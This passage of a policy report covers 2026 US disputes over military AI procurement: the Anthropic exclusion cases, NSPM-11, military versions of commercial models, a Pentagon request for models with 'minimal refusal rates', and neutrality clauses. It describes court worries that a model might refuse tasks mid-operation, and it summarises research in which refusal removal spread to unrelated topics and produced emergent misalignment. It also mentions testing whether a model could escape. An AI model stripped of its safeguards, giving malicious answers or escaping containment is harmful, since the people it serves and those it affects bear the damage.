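| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | A longer list that includes sabotage and "manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation set aside | 25 September 2026: exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

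Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared attacks through a global supply chain. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Before excluding a company, the defense secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The law covers only national security systems, so it gave Hegseth no authority to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business.

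### The California ruling

In March, Judge Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation while the case went on. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had stopped defending Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued mainly that it didn't trust Anthropic. Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.

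She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memo had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown, and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government's later conduct made its fear of sabotage harder to believe. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

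Lin's reasoning also limits what a government can do through procurement. When the government acts as a customer, courts give it more freedom to react to a contractor's speech, for example by ending a contract. Lin held that the government had gone beyond a customer's powers by banning Anthropic from all federal work and telling private firms to boycott it. In her view, the government wanted to make an example of the company, presumably to deter other AI developers and defence contractors, and governing how a whole industry behaves is a sovereign's role. A buyer's rule becomes a de facto standard partly because other suppliers see what happens to the one that refuses. Under this ruling, the Pentagon may end that supplier's contract, even if others take a lesson from it, but may not punish the supplier across the rest of its business.

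Lin's ruling restored Anthropic's right to compete for contracts. It did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the Pentagon could still prefer a supplier that accepted the clause.

### The D.C. Circuit and the meaning of "manipulate"

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

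In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Rao joined. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the court read the statute to apply when anyone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation and so stop it from doing its job. That verb does not require a bad motive, and the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court reasoned that Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a version. Anthropic had answered that it has no remote kill switch, but in the court's view the Pentagon cannot use a frozen model for ever and must keep accepting new versions, each of which might refuse a task the previous one performed.

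Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and make operations fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon could end all dealings with Anthropic without studying every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. A museum rule against visitors who "smash, deface or otherwise alter" a statue would not normally apply to a restorer, who also alters statues. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's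 demands or risk the same designation.

Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better. If training a model to refuse some requests counts as manipulating it, most developers of commercial models create the same risk, including the Pentagon's current suppliers. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains of new uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In the majority's favour, "any person" is a broad phrase, and a model that refuses an order in combat does the same damage whatever its developer intended.

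The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit found that the reason was the company's refusal of an essential contract term, not its views on AI regulation. Hegseth's post supports both accounts, since he demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose and also attacked the company's ideology. A court filing favours Lin's account. In it, the government said it feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have prevented the exclusion.

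The rulings are compatible because they rest on different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. The Justice Department had told Lin even before she ruled that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

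On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that the Pentagon invoked urgency in a single sentence to avoid giving notice, and that the company received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. It also renews its claim of retaliation. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

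### NSPM-11: no disabling, and an order to end contracts

While both cases were under way, President Trump made the Pentagon's position policy for all national security agencies. He signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum, on 5 June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval.

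This is partly a security requirement, but it also restricts what a developer can do in good faith. If a developer discovered that a deployed targeting model sometimes mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, it would have to tell the government and wait for approval before correcting or suspending the model. The wait protects soldiers from losing a tool mid-mission, but it also keeps the faulty model in use. Because the rule covers what a company is able to do, regardless of its intent, OpenAI's power to update its filters might violate the rule unless the government approves each material change.

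NSPM-11 requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. They can end a contract for default, which means the supplier is at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The requirement also covers contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency can grant a waiver of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations or testing, but its head must report the waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

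The memorandum does not define "repeatedly" or "pattern", so a developer cannot tell whether refusing two clauses would count. The policies it protects also require AI to be reliable and controllable, and forbid its use for unlawful surveillance. An agency could therefore use the same order against a supplier that kept delivering unreliable models. Nothing in the text favours either use, though the Anthropic dispute makes it clear that officials were thinking of suppliers that refuse clauses.

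NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. A contract limit that refers to government policy can loosen when the government changes that policy. OpenAI says its contract locks in the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", but Tillipman notes that outsiders cannot judge how that works without the full text. If the wording does not lock in the current version, the Pentagon can loosen OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons by rewriting the directive.

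### The price of keeping a limit

Anthropic stood to lose far more from the designation than its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the contract's annual value. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

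The worst of this did not happen, partly because Lin blocked the measures within a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was higher than in the whole first half of the year. Keeping the limits also had commercial value, since the boycott of ChatGPT helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Anthropic might have lost civilian customers by accepting the clause. A developer with less revenue, or one unknown to the public, would find it much harder to refuse.

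The clause need not change the models civilians use. It applies to military contracts, and Anthropic already had a separate government version with its own usage policy. Civilian models could change if a developer trained one model for both markets and removed refusals the Pentagon disliked, or if civilian agencies adopted the same term, as GSA has proposed.

The purchasing rule removed a safety limit for the military without any finding that the limit was unnecessary. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the "any lawful use" clause does not require anyone to test that before relying on the model. The Pentagon could just as easily have written Anthropic's two exceptions into every AI contract, making them a minimum requirement for all suppliers. Because it chose the opposite clause, a limit that Anthropic had kept for two years lasted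 only until the Pentagon could switch to another developer.

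## Military versions of commercial models

A rule that changes a model's behaviour affects civilians only if they use the same model as the military. Suppliers and officials describe the Pentagon's models as "custom", "special" or "military-specific" versions of products that the public can buy. These labels can mean that the model was trained differently or that an identical model runs on a more secure server.

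### How two versions can differ

A public chatbot might refuse to discuss any document marked "Secret", because a civilian who pastes one in may be leaking it. An intelligence analyst handles such documents all day, so the same refusal would make the chatbot useless for that work.

The developer could fine-tune a copy of the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on examples of helpful answers about classified documents. A cheaper option is a system instruction, text that the model receives before every request, stating that the user has a security clearance. If the refusal comes from a filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers, the developer can loosen the filter. Hosting and access rules determine where the model runs and who can use it. They let the developer give the analyst a version that it would not release to the public, but they don't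 change the model's answers.

| Method | What a contract can specify | What somebody outside the deal can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A result, such as the share of agreed questions that the model must answer | Nothing without access to the military version |
| System instructions | The exact wording | Nothing, unless the developer or buyer publishes the text |
| Filters | What they block and who may change them | Very little, though a blank answer suggests a filter |
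| Hosting and access | Location, security level and permitted users | Whether the service holds the required authorisation |

Pentagon testers could put the same set of questions to the military and commercial versions and compare the answers. That would show how much their behaviour differs, but not always why, since a refusal can look the same whether it comes from the model's weights or from an instruction. Independent researchers can't make this comparison because they can subscribe to the public version but have no access to the classified network where the military version runs.

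### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov on 5 June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Anthropic wrote that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence documents and certain languages. It limited access to people working in classified environments. The company said Claude Gov underwent the same safety testing as its other models, but it did not publish a comparison of the results.

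Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its California lawsuit, describes a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude for classified networks and says that Claude Gov is less prone to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis. The military version therefore differs from the public model in its weights as well as its usage policy. Anthropic had already trained a model to refuse the military less when the Pentagon excluded the company for keeping two limits.

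### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official news story by Lopez, calls this a "special version of Gemini" cleared for Impact Level 5. The Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. MeriTalk reported that more than 1.7 million of the Pentagon's three million personnel had used the platform by then.

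As OpenAI's product shows, the labels are a poor guide to how military versions differ from commercial ones. In June 2025, OpenAI (2025) began offering governments "custom models for national security" on a limited basis. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised a "custom version" of ChatGPT for the platform. Two days later, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that this was the same ChatGPT the public used, with its standard safeguards, so it might still refuse some requests.

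Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI customised the hosting but did not change the model. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) supports this reading. A defence official told the outlet that controlled unclassified information cannot go on a commercial model, so the Pentagon had to build a separate environment. Officials described only security differences and did not mention new training or fewer refusals. But the product, now called ChatGPT Mil, launched more than six months after Albergotti's report, and OpenAI could have changed the model in that time.

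Before the launch, two agencies had to approve the system's security. A former official told Nextgov that DISA, the Pentagon's computing agency, builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Testing whether a model can escape concerns its behaviour but doesn't measure how often it is wrong.

According to Albergotti, Google and xAI removed some restrictions from their models when they agreed to "all lawful uses". If so, Gemini and Grok on GenAI.mil may differ more from their public versions than ChatGPT does. Neither company has published what it changed.

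### Filters on classified networks

OpenAI and Google accepted different terms for filters when they moved onto classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, says that the company keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack of filters and monitoring, and that it will not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. OpenAI also claimed that other laboratories had reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. This claim fits what Anthropic disclosed about Claude Gov, although OpenAI made it while defending its own deal.

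In April, Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon that requires it to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google, which cites reporting by The Information. The clause lets the Pentagon change what the system blocks without asking Google to retrain a model. Civilians would not notice the change, because a filter on a classified network is separate from the one on the public service. More than 600 Google employees had urged the company to refuse the agreement. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, objecting that the company "can't veto usage".

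On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that the Pentagon's move of classified work from Claude to these rivals was about 90% complete and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) calls the replacements "military-tuned", but none of the officials it quotes described any change to training or refusals. Michael, who is not a neutral judge because he had pushed for the switch, said that users of Maven, a military intelligence system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both.

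Hosting rules can matter more to users than the choice of model. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions, which kept them from building agents or connecting a model to an inbox.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published documents obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit against the Pentagon. Its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, numbered P00003. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

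Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for this. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an early department draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract did not include it.

The evidence on whether OpenAI ever agreed is mixed. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then said it was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if the phrase had appeared in a contract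 that the two sides later replaced. OpenAI's denial is broader, since Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI built such a model. Its contract for classified networks, signed on 27 February, has a section with the same "Mission Models" heading, but the government redacted all of its text. OpenAI's promise not to supply "guardrails off" models does not fully rule one out, because a model can have safety training and still refuse much less than the public one. The wider set of more than 400 pages, covered in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), also includes a fully redacted section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's contract. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks.

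Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. It might also mean something closer to Claude Gov, which refuses less when it handles secret documents. The clause supports either reading because it does not specify which requests the model should stop refusing.

The clause is also too vague to test because "minimal" sets no numerical limit. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates et al., 2026) shows how compliance could be measured. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might consider unsafe, and the researchers counted how many each of 31 public models answered. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7%, Gemini 3 Flash 42.4%, Claude 4.5 Opus 39.2% and GPT 5.2 only 4.2%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the gap may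 help explain why the Pentagon put the request to OpenAI. The veterans chose questions likely to cause refusals, so refusal rates for everyday military work would be much lower.

A contract that set only a target answer rate would reward a model that answered everything, including unlawful requests. The contract would also need to list requests that the model must refuse.

### What else changes when a model refuses less

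Developers may find it hard to reduce refusals on one subject without affecting others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Mistral and Qwen, to stop refusing questions in one area and then measured refusals in several others. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model refused before and after this training.

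| Model | Area targeted | Cybersecurity | General safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Cybersecurity | 67 → 6 | 94 → 64 | 96.5 → 94.5 |
| Qwen | Cybersecurity | 93 → 10 | 98 → 91 | 100 → 94.5 |
| Mistral | General safety | 67 → 10 | 94 → 37 | 96.5 → 39.5 |
| Qwen | General safety | 93 → 13 | 98 → 18 | 100 → 62 |

The effects of training on cybersecurity stayed mostly within that subject, particularly in Qwen. Training on general safety, a broad category of dangerous requests, also removed many refusals about religious bias, a seemingly unrelated subject. The effects tended to spread to subjects that the model represents internally in similar ways.

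Mushtaq and colleagues partly restored the lost refusals by adding examples of refusals worth keeping. Mistral's refusal rate then recovered to 69.5% on cybersecurity, slightly above its original level, but only to 56.5% on bias. Frontier models are far larger and their developers have better methods, so these figures are a poor guide to how much Claude Gov changed. The results still justify testing a military version on subjects where the buyer did not ask for changes.

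Training can have worse side effects than missing refusals. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that this misalignment spreads easily between subjects when the task, such as giving advice, stays the same, but much less when the task changes. Further training can reverse it, even with examples unlike the original ones. The study trained models on deliberately harmful answers, whereas a developer would presumably train a military model on correct ones. The results therefore matter most if some of the military's training data is bad.

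Removing refusals can also make a model worse at other tasks. FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for EdgeRunner AI, modified one of the company's military models to refuse less. Its answer rate on the veterans' questions rose from 3% to 69.5%, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. Raising the answer rate to 93% lowered those scores by 14%. The researchers conclude that the military needs models trained for it from an early stage, but they have a commercial interest in that conclusion because EdgeRunner sells such models.

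A "military-tuned" model does not necessarily answer more military questions. Before the modification in the same experiment, EdgeRunner had already fine-tuned this model for military work, but the model answered only 3% of the questions, the same share as the open OpenAI model it was based on.

### What a second version costs

These cases show that S, the cost of a separate version in the first section's model, comes mainly from running the model in a separate environment. Security rules already require GenAI.mil suppliers to do this, whatever the Pentagon wants the model to answer. Once that environment exists, changing the model's behaviour inside it is relatively cheap.

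Suppose, again with invented figures, that the environment costs $15 million a year and a low-refusal copy adds $1 million for each of six new releases. S is then $21 million, of which the rule on refusals accounts for only $6 million. R, the cost of making the public model equally permissive, might again be $250 million, or more if reducing refusals in one area also weakened them elsewhere. A developer earning a D of $40 million from defence sales would build the military copy and keep $19 million. Security requirements unrelated to behaviour therefore make it cheaper for military and civilian models to diverge.

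Time pressure may limit how far military versions diverge from commercial models. Hegseth wanted new models available within 30 days of their public release, but ChatGPT Mil took from February to the end of August. In June, OpenAI still expected to launch it in early July. Fine-tuning and retesting every release would add to these delays. Changing a filter is quicker and leaves the weights the same for everybody, so I expect suppliers to prefer it where it is enough.

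As long as the weights are shared, some military requirements could still affect the models civilians use. If the Pentagon demanded a model that invented fewer sources, the developer would probably improve the training of the shared model, because its other customers want the same thing. R could then be negative. Sharing weights also means that military users get civilian safeguards, as they did when OpenAI first offered its standard ChatGPT for GenAI.mil.

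A low-refusal copy could harm civilians even if they never use it, because anyone who stole its weights would have a powerful model with some of its safeguards already removed. The less a military version refuses, the more its developer needs the strict protection of weights that Congress ordered in Section 1513.

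## "Unbiased AI" clauses: written rules for what a model says

The US government's rules on models' accuracy and political neutrality are public, unlike the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates". On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, aimed at "woke AI". The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy.

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily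 see them.

If a soldier asks whether the army should bring back conscription, a neutral model would set out the arguments without picking a side, though it could write a one-sided speech on request. If the soldier asks when conscription ended, the model only has to give the correct date. Because there is an exception for judgements that users can see, developers can also comply by keeping a contested instruction in the model and publishing it.

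The administration argues that officials need accurate answers and that a nonpartisan government should not pay for a tool that favours one side. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. These are failures of accuracy and even-handedness, but they concern images, and the order's requirements cover language models.

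### What suppliers must hand over

OMB director Vought's (2025) memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into instructions for agencies. They must require compliance with the two principles in every new solicitation or order for a language model. For image and voice generators, they follow the memorandum's guidance on documents "where practicable". Military departments must comply too. National security systems, such as weapons, are exempt, as they are from Section 508, but OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too.

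Agencies must request at least four things from a supplier:

- An acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model.
- A model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores.
- Resources for users, such as tutorials.
- A way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which an ordinary email inbox is enough.

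An agency that wants more assurance can ask about the system instructions, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. It can also request the results of the supplier's own bias tests. Vought advises agencies not to demand model weights or other sensitive technical data if they can avoid it.

Agencies can use these documents as a minimum requirement or, if the solicitation provides for it, to compare bids. Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material", as Energy's letter does, so that they can terminate a contract for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

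M-26-04 does not ban any model or set a passing score. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the new duties as transparency requirements, which is accurate for the minimum list. A large developer already publishes most of the items on that list. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The Pentagon's three templates

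The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their buying policies. In a memorandum, John Tenaglia, who heads the office for contracting policy, told the military services, several commands and the Pentagon's agencies that they must comply with the order and M-26-04 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

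He attached three templates. The first is a memorandum in which the office that needs the model selects the transparency requirements for that purchase. The second is standard solicitation text listing the documents bidders must submit. The third is language for the statement of work, the part of a contract that describes what the supplier must do.

Each part of the Pentagon may adapt this language to the context and risk of a purchase. An army recruiting office that wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions might demand the results of political bias tests. A depot that wants summaries of repair manuals could reasonably ask only for the four basic documents, because a biased answer is less likely there and would do less harm. But two offices could ask for different evidence about the same model used for the same job, so suppliers do not face a single Pentagon standard for neutrality.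 A developer could save effort by preparing one file that satisfies the strictest office and sending it to all of them.

Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the Department of War, which also ordered the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, called for benchmarks of "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying AI. He wrote that the Pentagon must not employ models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objective answers. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, agrees in its *Tech leader* that military AI needs to be factually accurate, but asks what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". Tenaglia's templates, as Harper describes them, call for documents and contain no such benchmark.

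### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the acquisition letter behind its AI clause, is much more specific. It also covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. But it excludes management and operating contracts, under which private organisations run most of the department's laboratories, including the nuclear weapons laboratories. The department says applying the policy to research is too complex for now and promises further guidance.

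Under the clause, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless the user asks for a particular perspective. The supplier has to test for bias, re-verify compliance every year, and warn the department in advance of material changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. If the department finds systematic bias, the supplier must fix it for free, possibly by adjusting the model itself. A supplier that does not correct a violation in time can lose payment, receive a bad performance record or have its contract terminated.

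The truth-seeking half of the clause has more to do with safety, because following it would make a model more dependable whatever the model's politics. Suppliers must take reasonable steps to reduce invented content, document the subjects on which the model is unreliable and tell users when a person should review its answers. If the department reports repeated inaccuracies, the supplier must take corrective measures at its own expense.

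Because of flow-down, these duties can apply to companies that have no control over the model. For example, a consultancy that uses a commercial chatbot to write reports for the department cannot retrain the chatbot, though it can choose another model, add instructions or ask the developer for help. Vought's memorandum recognises that a reseller may have less information than the original developer, but Energy's clause makes no general allowance for this.

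### GSA's clause, from the draft to the final text

GSA's clause can matter more to the market because many agencies, including military ones, buy through its contracts. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. It would have let the government use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited refusals based on a supplier's discretionary policies, but it exempted suppliers from having to retrain their models to comply. A supplier would probably have had to remove a filter that enforced its own policy but could have left refusals that came from training.

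The draft also required "commercial efforts" to keep the system neutral and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. It banned foreign AI and any use of government data to train models for other customers. The government could run its own bias tests at any time without showing the supplier the questions. Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training a model to pass, but makes a failing score hard to dispute.

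Contractors objected strongly, and GSA published a revised draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to correct problems before termination. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower licence for the government. But the requirements still applied to the entire supply chain (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

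This remained one of the main complaints in more than 75 comments on the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, whose software runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does, and argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule. Nvidia warned that the clause would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their publishers may have no dealings with the government and could not accept its terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, another contractors' group, wrote that companies generally cannot guarantee the neutrality of a model they operate but did not make.

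GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a deviation from its regulations, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the text no longer bans partisan judgements. Suppliers must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective and to have it acknowledge uncertainty.

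The final clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, but generally excludes tools a contractor uses only internally. It overrides conflicting usage policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The government can suspend use of the model at any time.

The final text also protects information that the government reveals just by using a model. If a military transport office suddenly asked a chatbot hundreds of questions about one foreign port, the pattern might expose a planned movement even if none of the questions was secret. Hosting and support companies may see government data only as needed to perform the contract.

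Suppliers have seven days to report a material change that makes a model more biased or less truthful, or that weakens its safety guardrails. They have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. On request, they must provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

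| | Energy, May 2026 | GSA draft, March 2026 | GSA final text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of neutrality | No systematic favour to any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | "Commercial efforts" to be neutral and nonpartisan | None stated; "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Who tests for bias | The supplier | The government, with questions it may keep secret | The government, if it chooses |
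| Who else must comply | Subcontractors at all tiers | Every company that provides or operates the AI | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Cost of failure | Withheld payment or termination | Termination and all reasonable costs of removing the system | Termination, with removal costs capped at 25% of the order |

M-26-04 still applies despite GSA's retreat. An agency that buys a model through GSA must still include contract terms on both principles, so it may need to add its own neutrality clause. Jessica Tillipman said "Hallelujah" to the removal of the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause, but noted that the executive order limits how far GSA can go (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

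### How to measure neutrality

Both M-26-04 and Energy's clause mention prompt pairs. For example, a tester might ask a model for the best case for raising defence spending and then, in a separate conversation, for the best case for cutting it. A person or another model then compares the two answers for quality, length, tone and willingness to help. The model has treated the pair unevenly if it writes three strong pages for one side and a reluctant paragraph for the other.

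In a hypothetical test of 200 pairs, a model treats 170 evenly, gives the left-wing request the better answer in 20, and gives the right-wing request the better answer in 10. If each uneven pair were equally likely to favour either side, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence of a left-wing lean. The same proportions in a test of 2,000 pairs would be strong evidence, because chance would produce such a split less than once in a million tries, although the model treats 85% of pairs evenly in both tests.

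Somebody still has to decide whether the lean is big enough to matter. In the larger test, the left comes out ahead in an extra 5% of pairs. Energy's clause prohibits "systematic" bias but does not specify how many pairs to run or how large a difference is acceptable. It also describes the tests as both "Contractor provided" and "Government-defined", so it is unclear who writes the questions.

The choice of questions can determine the result of a test for political evenness. Requests for arguments for and against a tax make a fair pair, but requests to list two politicians' crimes do not if one politician has committed more. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) also showed that models answered a political questionnaire differently when they had to pick an option than when they could answer freely. A model that refuses every political request can get a perfect score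 for evenness, but it would be useless to an analyst who covers foreign elections.

Another approach is to ask the public. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most of the models leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. This is evidence that the administration's complaint is not just partisan. But an answer can seem slanted to most people and still be correct, so a model trained to please such judges might violate the truth-seeking principle to satisfy the neutrality principle.

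Developers' own tests show how hard it would be for a contracting officer to compare suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic each designed their own test and used their own model as the main grader. In October 2025 OpenAI published an evaluation with about 500 questions, which scored answers for faults such as expressing a political opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias, a figure that is small partly because most everyday questions have nothing to do with politics. A month later Anthropic published a test based on prompt pairs, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated 94% of pairs even-handedly and OpenAI's GPT-5 treated 89% even-handedly.

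An officer could comply with M-26-04 without looking at any of these figures, because the four basic documents need not include a political bias test. For a low-risk purchase, the officer will probably collect the documents and confirm that all four are there. Although the rule is written to govern a model's behaviour, it mostly requires paperwork unless an agency pays for testing.

### Vagueness and compelled viewpoints

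The most persuasive objection is that suppliers can't tell what the rule forbids. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing models for bias but told Will she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the model's developer. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees less room for political abuse in GSA's final clause than in its drafts, but thinks an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

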